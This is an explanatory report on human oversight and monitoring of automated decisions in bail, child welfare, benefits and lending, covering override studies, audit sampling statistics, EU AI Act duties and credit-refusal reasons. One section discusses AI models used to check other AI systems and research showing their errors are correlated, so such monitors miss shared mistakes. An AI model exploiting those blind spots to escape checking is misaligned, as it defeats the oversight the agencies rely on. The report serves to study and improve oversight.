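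Punishing reviewers for mistakes may not improve oversight. If a benefit official faces questions only when she clears someone later found to have committed fraud, she can protect herself by approving every flag. If her screen shows "refer for checks" instead of a probability of 0.71, she has less information and more protection from blame for following the recommendation.

### Are judges' overrides any good?

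*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether overrides made decisions more accurate. It covered a large city in the eastern United States where judges saw two risk scores, each from 1 to 6, and a recommendation to release or detain. The data ran from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The judges overrode about 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain.

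The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Otherwise the comparison would be unfair, because a strict judge releases fewer risky people. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are rearrested. If the 80 defendants the algorithm ranked as lowest-risk include only 14 such people, the judge's choices raised the misconduct rate from 17.5% to 20%. A judge who followed the algorithm's ranking but released fewer people would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm at that release rate.

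As with refused loans, nobody sees what detained defendants would have done if released. But cases reached the judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges had similar defendants. The researchers could compare misconduct under strict and lenient judges, and extend the trend to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone below a given score. Without this step, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

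Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and used the facts available to it in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The two groups had similar demographics, politics and experience, though the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

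The weaker judges also put too much weight on facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

One objection is that judges may care about things the study doesn't count. But the law in this city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar across kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants. A stronger objection is that new arrests partly reflect where police patrol, so a judge who allows for that could look worse than she is. This can't easily explain the whole result, which also held for missed court dates alone.

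These judges have legal authority and a detailed report on each defendant, so on paper they meet the first two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Most of them still make decisions worse, which suggests that people can have useful information without knowing how much weight to give it.

### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. Reports above a certain risk level received a "mandatory" label, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

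The county later discovered that the tool had calculated some scores from wrong inputs, often by recording zero for something in a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues could therefore compare the scores that staff had seen with the scores they should have seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

The staff gave the tool some weight. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%.

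Staff also did not follow the tool blindly. When it showed a score between 11 and 15 that was too low, they investigated almost 60% of the reports, compared with around 30% of other reports in the same range. More than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. Reports that qualified for the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score staff saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

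Staff were much less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports with a mandatory label and 57% of those given the label by mistake. Below the highest scores, they hardly distinguished between inflated scores and correct ones. This matters for fraud flags, where an inflated score is the error that hurts an innocent person.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the staff did well. The staff had heard the call, and they could open the original records, including the family history that the tool had miscounted, and had time to do so. They had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

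The staff may not have noticed anything wrong with the tool. They may just have kept judging each call partly on its merits, which would have made their decisions follow the correct scores more closely than the faulty ones. If so, a reviewer can limit the damage from a fault without diagnosing it. However, most of the errors were small, and the study couldn't separate the effects of training, time and access to records.

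### When to let people override

| Reviewers | What they knew that the system didn't | Effect of their discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers and HR staff | Nothing about the applicants | Choices no better than random |
| Most bail judges | Details of the charges and the defendant's life, which they often misjudged | More misconduct |
| The best tenth of bail judges | Similar details, better used | Less misconduct |
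| Hotline staff | The call itself, and the correct records | Caught many scores that were too low, but few that were too high |

Discretion seems to add information when the reviewer knows a relevant fact that the system lacks or has wrong. If the official reviewing the warehouse worker's case learns from her employer that the wages on file belong to someone else, he should override the flag, however accurate the system usually is. If he has only reread the same facts and formed a different impression, there is much less reason to trust him over a well-tested model, and his impression may reflect a stereotype.

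An agency could therefore ask officials to name the fact behind each override. Asking for reasons only when they disagree with the system would deter overrides, as Sterz and colleagues warn, so the agency should also require reasons for a random sample of cases where they agree. If an official thinks the system is using something it shouldn't, such as nationality, the complaint should go to someone who can change or stop the system, because correcting one file doesn't protect the other people it affects.

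The agency also needs to know which of its reviewers make good decisions, and the bail study suggests that it can't judge this by their experience. The agency could instead assign files at random, recheck some of each official's decisions and compare the results by claimant group. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the team behind the Joint Research Centre experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases. This would give the professionals the feedback they requested, and would probably help more than another warning about bias.

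Green proposes that before an agency starts using an algorithm, it must show in writing that its form of oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions, and then win approval after a public review. The judges and the bankers would have failed that test. The hotline staff might have passed, but only because their county kept the faulty scores and let outsiders study them.

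## How a system is monitored after it goes live

Tests before launch can't show how a system will perform two years later, after people's jobs, the benefit rules and perhaps the software have changed. Policies therefore often call for "continuous" monitoring, which could mean that a person checks every decision or that an analyst reviews a spreadsheet once a quarter.

### What "continuous" can mean

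The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, separates several things that people call continuous. The contents list that DIN published in August 2026 has three groups of measures, and in a benefit agency they might look like this:

- *Retrospective review.* Officials recheck a sample of last month's decisions. This gives an error rate, but the people in the sample have already lived with the result.
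- *Alert-triggered intervention.* Software watches for a set condition and calls a person when it occurs. If the system flags twice as many claims as usual on a Tuesday, a manager can hold that day's letters. It works only for conditions that somebody thought of beforehand.
- *Continuous monitoring.* A person watches the system as it runs and can step in at any moment. This is realistic in a control room that gets a few alerts an hour, and hopeless for software that decides 10,000 claims overnight.

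The right choice depends largely on how fast a wrong decision does harm, and the draft has a clause on the time available to react. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. One example would be software that blocks card payments in a fraction of a second, because people can only usefully set limits before the payment or review the decision after it.

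The draft also includes testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act covers only awareness of it. An obvious way to test for it would be to plant errors in the files that reviewers check. The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so a benefit agency that buys its software would probably encounter these measures through the provider's instructions.

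### From the log to the off switch

Monitoring starts with a log in which the agency records, for every case, the facts the system used, its output, the software version and threshold, and what the official decided, including any override. Without the original output, nobody can later tell whether the system or the official made the mistake. A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), covers logging.

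An auditor then draws a random sample of the month's decisions, including approvals and claims the system never flagged. US quality control in food assistance and testing of automated property valuations also use random samples. Complaints and unusual files help auditors find faults, but they can't be used to estimate an error rate because nobody knows how typical they are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal from a different field, would let auditors choose much of what they examine but keep a portion random so that they can track trends.

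The same proposal recommends relying on signs of risk when failures are rare. If a fault affects a share f of all files, a random sample of n files contains at least one case with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one file in 1,000 contains someone else's wages, a sample of 500 files has a 39% chance of including such a file. Raising that chance to 90% requires a sample of 2,302. A search for identity numbers that appear under two names would probably find the fault much sooner.

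Next, an experienced official decides each sampled case again without seeing the system's answer or the original decision. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) makes a similar comparison for tools that approve the eligibility of routine work-permit applicants. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) describes an ongoing check on whether officers reach the same positive decisions as the tools. In ordinary processing, officers receive a spreadsheet with the tool's sorting result. If the officers doing the check also saw that result, their agreement would be much weaker evidence that the tool was right.

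Auditors also make mistakes. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases and the auditor is independently wrong in 1%, they will disagree in about 3% of cases, and about a third of the system's apparent errors will be the auditor's mistakes. In a sample of 500 files, that is about 15 disagreements, which a second auditor can resolve in a day.

The agency compares the number of confirmed errors with a limit it set in advance. If the errors exceed that limit, someone has to find out whether they come from one office, one data source, one kind of claimant or one software update. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist on human oversight includes questions about root-cause analysis after failures and operators' authority to suspend the system.

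How the agency responds to errors depends on their cause. If 20 of 500 audited decisions were wrong, about 400 of the month's 10,000 probably were, and the audit has identified only 20 of the people affected. The agency should search its log for similar cases and reopen them. It can restrict the system, for example by ignoring its flags on shift workers until the developers have fixed the fault, or switch it off if the agency still has staff who know how to do the work.

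The draft standard includes moving a system to a "safe state", and an agency needs to decide what that is before an emergency. In benefits, it should probably mean that existing payments continue, because stopping every payment when the system fails would protect only the budget.

### Five hundred audits a month

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that auditing live systems should be treated as a statistical problem, in which the auditor watches for violations of a limit under uncertainty.

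Suppose the agency audits 500 of its 10,000 monthly decisions and knows from experience that 2% are wrong. It will find 10 errors on average, but by chance alone it may find six one month and 14 the next. A common rule, the three-sigma limit, sets the alarm three standard deviations above the average:

limit = np + 3√(np(1 − p))

Here n is the number of decisions audited and p is the usual error rate. The limit is 10 + 3 × 3.13, or about 19.4, so 20 errors trigger the alarm. If the error rate stays at 2%, a false alarm occurs about once in 27 years.

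If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the audit finds 20 errors on average, and the alarm goes off in only about 53% of months. There is a 22% chance that it stays silent for two months running, while some 200 extra people a month get a wrong decision. A larger sample helps a great deal:

| Audited per month | Staff time, at half an hour each | Errors needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm at a 3% error rate | At a 4% error rate |
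|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 hours | 20 | 12% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 500 hours | 34 | 25% | 85% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 hours | 59 | 57% | Over 99% |

Even 2,000 audits will often miss a rise from 2% to 3%, which is still 100 more wrong decisions a month.

If the limit is lowered to two standard deviations, 17 errors in 500 trigger the alarm. It then catches a doubling of the error rate in about 78% of months and gives a false alarm roughly once in three years. The three-sigma rule comes from manufacturing, where stopping a production line unnecessarily is expensive. A benefit agency that investigates a false alarm loses a few days of an analyst's time, so the lower limit looks like the better choice.

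### Why error rates change

A system's performance can drift without any change to its software. The system in the earlier fairness example wrongly flags 30% of honest shift workers and 3.7% of other honest claimants. If a large warehouse opens nearby and the number of shift workers among the 9,800 honest claimants grows from 500 to 1,500, wrongful flags rise from 490 to about 753. This raises the overall false positive rate from 5% to 7.7%, although the rate within each group stays the same.

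An agency could notice this without knowing who had committed fraud, by counting shift workers in incoming claims. Other drift is harder to see. If employers begin reporting wages a month late, honest people's declared earnings will stop matching their tax files, and a mismatch that used to suggest fraud will often be due only to late reporting.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for declines in performance. An agency needs both because the data can change without hurting performance, and performance can fall while the data look normal. Neither test is routine even in medicine. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance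 after deployment.

Monitoring is harder for lenders because they learn outcomes late. A borrower may default two years after the loan, when the model has already made thousands more decisions. Missed first payments are an earlier sign, but only as long as they continue to predict default. A blind second decision gives a result immediately, but it shows only whether another competent person would have decided the same way. That comes close to showing whether a decision was correct when a benefit has fixed rules, but with a loan both people may be wrong about the borrower.

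The lender's decision can also help cause the outcome. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a borrower who is rated high-risk by a model and charged a higher interest rate. Suppose 8% of such borrowers would default at the ordinary rate, but 12% default at the higher rate because the payments are harder to meet. If the model predicted 12%, its prediction will exactly match the default rate observed in monitoring. The lender could detect the effect by offering the ordinary rate to a few of these borrowers chosen at random.

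The missing outcomes of refused applicants also affect comparisons between groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the disparity measured among approved borrowers is not a reliable guide to the disparity among all applicants.

### Counting overrides

Override rates are cheap to collect, and managers like them because they come straight from the log. But a low rate fits both an accurate system and an unchecked one, as in these two invented offices, each with 1,000 recommendations:

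| | Careful office | Careless office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 16 | 17 |
| Correct ones overridden | 2 | 1 |
| Total overrides | 18 | 18 |
| Errors left after review | 6 | 84 |

Both offices report an override rate of 1.8%, so a target for overrides would not distinguish between them. A clerk who is five overrides short could also meet the target by overriding five files at random.

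Changes in the override rate are more informative. If errors double and staff work as before, overrides rise from 18 to about 34 in the careful office and 35 in the careless one. That could alert a manager weeks before the monthly audit. The rate could also rise because new staff arrived or a newspaper ran a story about wrongful refusals, so a rise is a reason to recheck files, not a measurement of error. A steady rate is even weaker evidence. The physicians who tested a failing AI on heart sounds grew more sceptical as it got worse, but not nearly fast enough.

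### When the software changes

After a system is updated, earlier audits are poor evidence about the new version, and the overall error rate can hide what changed. Suppose the old and new versions are each wrong in 200 of the same 10,000 cases, but only 120 of those cases overlap. The error rate is unchanged, but 80 people whom the old version would have treated correctly now get a wrong answer.

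The agency can find out by running the new version alongside the old one without acting on the new version's decisions. In yes-or-no decisions, exactly one version is right whenever they disagree, so officials need to recheck only the 160 disagreements, which takes 80 hours, to learn which version is better and whom the new one harms. This won't reveal the 120 errors that both versions make, so the agency still needs its random sample.

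Under the AI Act, a provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use, if the provider settled those changes in advance and documented them. Since providers of credit and benefit systems assess themselves, a deployer that wants evidence about an update from outside the provider will have to produce it.

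### Using one AI to check another

An AI checker could read all 10,000 files every month without tiring. It would add less if it made the same mistakes as the system it checks, as language models often do.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement that higher accuracy alone would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. The overlap was substantially higher for models that were individually accurate, and for models that shared a developer or base architecture. Using another company's model to check a system should therefore help, but the two models' errors still won't be independent.

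A newer paper, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), supports this. It compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when set to high effort. The researchers couldn't separate the possible causes, which include shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters.

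*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared how pairs of models, drawn from 15 that are openly downloadable, judged the same claims. The correlation between their errors was 0.25. The paper also tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Probes reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28.

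A correlation of 0.25 sounds mild, but it matters a good deal when errors are rare. If two AIs are each wrong in a share p of yes-or-no decisions and their errors have correlation ρ, the share in which both are wrong is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If a benefit system and its checker were each wrong 5% of the time, the system would make 500 errors in 10,000 cases. The checker would miss 25 of them (5%) if its errors were independent of the system's, but about 144 (29%) if the correlation between their errors were 0.25.

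A second AI would still be very useful as a checker. The two AIs would disagree on about 712 files, and the first system would be wrong in half of them, so officials could find about 356 errors by reading 7% of the caseload. But the agency might then treat agreement as proof that a decision is correct and stop auditing the other 9,288 files, which contain the remaining 144 errors. It should keep drawing its random sample from all the files and have people decide those cases. A checker with different information, such as a payroll record the first system never saw, would probably be more independent than a different model reading the same file.

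### What the AI Act requires

Articles 26 and 72 divide the work between the deployer, which sees the decisions, and the provider, which can change the system.

Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use and pass on relevant information. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend the system. It must immediately report any serious incident it identifies. The article sets no sample size or alarm threshold, so it is unclear whether a rise in wrongful refusals from 2% to 4% would require an agency to suspend the system.

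Deployers must keep any logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise. Six months is too short to check a prediction about the next two years. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep logs under financial services law instead, and they meet the monitoring duty by following that law's rules on internal governance. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data with providers, so providers are less able to learn about their systems' failures in police work.

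Article 72 requires the provider to run its own monitoring system for as long as the AI system is in use. The provider must follow a written plan, actively collect and analyse performance data from deployers or other sources, and check that the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. The 2026 amendments replaced a binding template for this plan, due in February 2026, with Commission guidance due by 2 September 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. That deadline is three months before the high-risk duties begin for providers of credit and benefit systems.

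The provider's most valuable contribution could be pooling audit results from the agencies that use its system. An agency that audits 500 decisions a month has a 12% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% with a three-sigma alarm. If ten agencies with the same rise send their results to the provider, the combined 5,000 audits would trigger the alarm about 96% of the time. But Article 72 states only that deployers "may" provide such data, so a provider would be wise to make sharing it a term of the contract.

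### What the DWP found

DWP has published monitoring results for its Universal Credit Advances Model, covering April 2024 to March 2025.

The department strengthens the design by hiding the model's rating from officials and by mixing in a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, so it can look for fraud that the model missed. Officials turned down high-risk requests 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample drawn from both groups. If that sample had been half high-risk and half low-risk, the ratio couldn't have exceeded two, so the department presumably took the same fraction of each group or weighted the results.

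The ratio doesn't show what share of the model's referrals officials clear, which is the figure an applicant would care about most. If officials reject 5% of the random sample, they reject about 15% of referrals and clear the other 85%. If they reject 20% of the sample, they reject 58% of referrals and clear 42%. DWP told MPs in a letter that it had no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact share of fraudulent requests. Its control sample should still allow at least a rough estimate.

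The department also compared groups. In this table, 1 means the same likelihood as for people aged 35 to 44 or, in the last row, for UK nationals:

| Group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that an official then refused the advance |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 |
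| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The oldest group made up only 0.1% of the data, so its figures are unreliable. The figures for people aged 55 to 65 are more reliable. The model referred them nearly three times as often as the comparison group, and those referrals were right much less often, so they were more than 2.8 times as likely to be referred and then cleared. Referrals of non-UK nationals were right about as often as those of UK nationals, but the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often, so their risk of a needless check was also more than twice as high.

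DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, kept the model running and decided to retrain it. It argued that an official always makes the decision, and that cleared applicants typically waited only one extra day for their money. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, by the NAO, Britain's public spending watchdog, described the findings more bluntly, saying that older claimants and non-UK nationals were being "over referred". Continuing was defensible because a one-day delay is a fairly small harm for most people, though it might be a greater one for someone with no money for food.

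The savings were also small. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from around 7,000 requests that officials rejected. The department paid out £800 million in advances in 2024/25 alone.

Outsiders can check little of this. According to its transparency record, DWP retrains the model after a significant fall in performance or if a fairness assessment finds disparities, but it withholds the model's version, design and training data. The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, saw classified information and was satisfied that the model doesn't use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. That rules out one explanation for the 2.27 disparity, but other facts about a claim could still produce it.

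In October 2026 an MP asked the department how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, and for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) shows that the department said it doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose which existing claims its staff should review. The department could publish how many people in each group were referred by that model and how many were cleared, which would be much more informative than another set of ratios.

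## Lending: model validation, reasons for refusal and underwriter discretion

Lenders have a stronger reason than benefit agencies to check their models, because a model that underestimates risk soon costs them money. A large US bank typically uses four safeguards. Specialists who did not build the model test it before use. Analysts later compare the defaults it predicted with those that happened. Underwriters, the staff who decide whether to lend, review borderline or unusual applications. The bank sends anyone it refuses a notice of the reasons.

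Suppose the warehouse worker applies for a car loan. The bank's model estimates the probability that she will default. Software approves applications below 10%, refuses those above 15% and sends the rest to an underwriter. These thresholds make sense only if the probabilities are roughly true, which the bank can check on earlier loans:

| Predicted default rate | Loans made | Defaults predicted | Actual defaults |
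|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 104 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 131 |
| 9% | 1,000 | 90 | 138 |

The four extra defaults in the first row could easily be chance. The gaps in the other two rows are about three and five standard deviations, so the model clearly underestimates risk there. It still ranks the groups in the right order, so a ranking measure such as AUROC could still look good. But people to whom it gives a 9% chance of default actually default about 14% of the time, and the software has been approving them without the underwriter review they needed. The bank can correct the probabilities or lower its thresholds. It can't run the same check on people it refused, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

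### Effective challenge

US regulators' 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, set out how banks should manage model risk. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps SR 11-7's central idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts critically analyse a model throughout its life and get it changed where necessary.

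These experts need relevant knowledge, independence, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. In the example above, the validator has to know that a model can rank applicants well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Her bonus shouldn't depend on how many loans the bank makes, and the lending department has to lower the threshold when she shows it is too high.

A bank should generally validate a model before using it. A bank with an urgent need can use the model before validating it, but should then consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that buys a model should still validate it, even if the vendor withholds the code and data.

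The 2026 guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, though KPMG reports that the regulators plan to request information about such models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

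Some of this is reasonable, since a small bank with one simple scorecard doesn't need a validation department. A more serious limitation for protecting applicants is that the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples are losses, faulty accounts and bad management decisions. A bank that wrongly refuses a sound borrower loses some interest and never discovers the mistake. Effective challenge is therefore likely to be much better at catching bad loans than wrongful refusals.

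### A rule for house prices

Mortgage lenders have a more concrete accuracy standard for one kind of model. An automated valuation model estimates what a home is worth, and the lender uses the estimate to decide how much it can safely lend. Since 1 October 2025, a rule from six federal agencies has required lenders to have quality controls for these models. According to the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), the controls must aim to:

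- justify strong confidence in the estimates
- stop people from tampering with the data
- keep out conflicts of interest where possible
- have someone test and review a random sample of valuations
- comply with anti-discrimination law.

The rule covers decisions to grant or change a mortgage on the borrower's main home, and some decisions about packaging mortgages into securities. It doesn't cover valuations used only to monitor existing loans.

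The agencies let each lender design controls to suit its own size and risks. One lender might compare 100 random valuations with sale prices every quarter and require at least 80 to be within 10% of the price. Another might check 100 a year and allow errors of 20%. The rule sets no numerical standard for distinguishing a good programme from a lax one. Even the stricter lender's test gives an imprecise result, because 80 successes in 100 are compatible with a true success rate of about 71% to 87%.

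The lender also has to decide whether overestimating and underestimating a home's value matter equally. For example, a lender might limit loans to 80% of a home's value and receive an application to borrow $240,000 against a home worth $300,000, which is exactly 80%. If the model underestimates the value by 10%, at $270,000, the loan appears to be 89% of the value and the lender refuses a sound application, which hurts the applicant immediately. If the model overestimates the value by 10%, at $330,000, the loan appears to be only 73% and the lender takes on more risk than it realises, but the applicant is not hurt immediately.

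Some commenters wanted the rule to apply to vendors, because lenders have no control over how the models are made. Others proposed an independent body to test the models. The agencies kept the duty on lenders, who may get help from vendors and outside testers. A shared tester seems useful because it could gather data on far more sales than any single lender and compare rival models on the same homes.

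### Do underwriters improve on the model?

Two large randomised experiments seem to give opposite results. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) describes the first, in which the lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later. A company called Credit2B sold them credit scores and credit-limit recommendations, which it calculated with a neural network.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, describes the design in detail. From 30 November 2018, about half of 428 lenders had an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower the model's recommended limit for each customer. They were instructed to use their expertise and private information. The other lenders saw only the model's recommendation, though they weren't strictly bound by it.

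Lenders with the slider moved credit between customers without lending more in total. Over the next two months, their late payments fell 13% more than the control group's. The gain came mainly from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little information. But the slider made payment performance worse for customers with several competing lenders. Lenders may have accepted more risk to win sales, since orders rose considerably more in the slider group.

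Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. The researchers also didn't register their subgroup comparisons in advance, and Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied a large US car lender that randomly assigned about 2 million applications to underwriters or a fully automated system. These led to around 140,000 loans. The automated system's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters' and 6.8% less likely to default, with a default rate of roughly 22% instead of 23.5%.

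Some of the extra profit may have come from borrowers, because the system's interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher on average, so better results for the lender are not necessarily better for applicants. But the underwriters also had poor incentives, because they were competing with other lenders to win loans. The lender restricted risky borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, and underwriters approved many risky borrowers just below that limit, at low rates. Among loans just below the limit, those made by the automated system were eight percentage points less likely to default within three years.

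| | Costello and colleagues | Jansen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A model with more discretion against the same model with less | People against full automation |
| Who decided | Suppliers with regular dealings with their customers | Underwriters assessing car buyers through dealers |
| Result | Discretion reduced late payments | Automation reduced defaults |
| Where people did worst | Customers with several competing lenders | Risky loans just below a limit |

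The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to, partly because the people in them had different information. A supplier may know that a customer has just won a big order, which isn't in the model's data, while a car underwriter mostly reads the same file as the software. The hard cases also differed. People helped with the companies on which the model had the least information, where someone has to find a missing fact. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters did much worse on risky and complex car loans, where someone has to combine many known facts, which software does better. In both studies, discretion went wrong when lenders were competing for the borrower.

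### Newer evidence on discretion

In another field experiment, reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), Wang, Zhang and Lu found that loan evaluators and an algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gain came from a small number of well-chosen overrides and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the algorithm's main reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed with it, but helped them notice when those reasons contradicted each other. They wrongly refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Explanations helped more here than in most experiments on AI advice, perhaps because a contradiction gives the evaluator something specific to check.

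In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) studied data from LendingClub, a US lending platform that selected some borrowers at random for human verification. Verified borrowers paid higher interest rates than others with identical credit profiles, and the increases helped predict defaults even after accounting for the rate the algorithm had set. Higher rates can themselves cause defaults, but statistical tests suggest that the reviewers were mostly detecting existing risk. They may also have raised rates out of caution.

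*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what loan officers contribute. At a Chinese small-business lender, 24 officers received an AI recommendation for each application, typically held a half-hour online meeting with the applicant and then decided. Across 18,490 approved loans, the officers raised profit by an average of about 0.2% of the amount lent, but they reduced it in about 43% of cases.

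Officers added more profit when their notes recorded facts from the meeting, such as relatives willing to support the business or proof that a lawsuit had been settled. They added less when the borrower came from their home town, when they were behind colleagues on approvals, and in the half hour before dinner. In July 2024 the company began to count defaults as well as approvals in officers' evaluations. After that, facts from the meetings added more profit, and conflicts of interest did less damage.

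The average gain is doubtful, because nobody observed what would have happened under the AI's terms. Liu (2026) objects that *The Value of Man in AI + Man* assumes each borrower would have defaulted just as often with the AI's loan. Officers lent more than the AI recommended, so if a larger loan pushed someone into default, the calculation counts that default against the AI too. The data also leave out every application that officers refused, where a wrongful override would hurt an applicant most.

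A lender could avoid both problems by letting the model alone decide a random share of the borderline applications it would normally send to underwriters. Comparing defaults and approvals in the two groups would show whether its own underwriters help. The lender should also stop paying them by the number of loans they approve, since several of these studies found that discretion did worst when officers had an incentive to approve loans.

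### Reasons that are true but useless

If the bank refuses the warehouse worker, it must give her its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, generally give the bank 30 days from her completed application to respond. Telling her that she did not reach the required score isn't enough. If she was in the borderline band and an underwriter then refused her, the reasons must cover both the score and the underwriter's assessment.

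With a points-based score, the lender can find her weakest factors by comparing her points with other people's. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison either with applicants who only just passed or with all applicants. Suppose she has 560 points and needs 600:

| Factor | Her points | Compared with people who just passed | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 180 | 5 lower | 60 lower |
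| Use of card limits | 120 | 30 lower | 55 lower |
| Age of oldest account | 90 | 45 lower | 45 lower |
| Recent credit applications | 170 | 35 higher | 35 higher |

A lender that gives two reasons would name the age of the applicant's oldest account and her card use under the first method, and her payment history and card use under the second. Both answers accurately reflect how she was scored. The first is probably more useful, because she wants to know why she didn't pass, and her payment history is almost as good as that of people who did.

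A complex model doesn't assign a fixed number of points to each fact about an applicant, because the effect of one fact depends on the others. A common way to measure each fact's contribution is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. The lender starts with a reference applicant, replaces that person's facts with the actual applicant's one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the prediction. A fact's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order of replacement.

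Say the reference applicant has a 5% risk of default and the warehouse worker has 20%, and they differ only in card use and regularity of income. Two different models could work like this:

| Predicted risk | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant | 5% | 5% |
| With her card use only | 8% | 13% |
| With her irregular income only | 7% | 12% |
| With both | 20% | 20% |

In model A, her card use adds three percentage points if it is entered first (from 5% to 8%) and 13 if it is entered second (from 7% to 20%), an average of eight. Her income adds two points if it is entered first and 12 if it is entered second, an average of seven. In model B, card use always adds eight points and income always adds seven. The Shapley values are the same in both models, so she receives the same notice, which cites high card use and irregular income.

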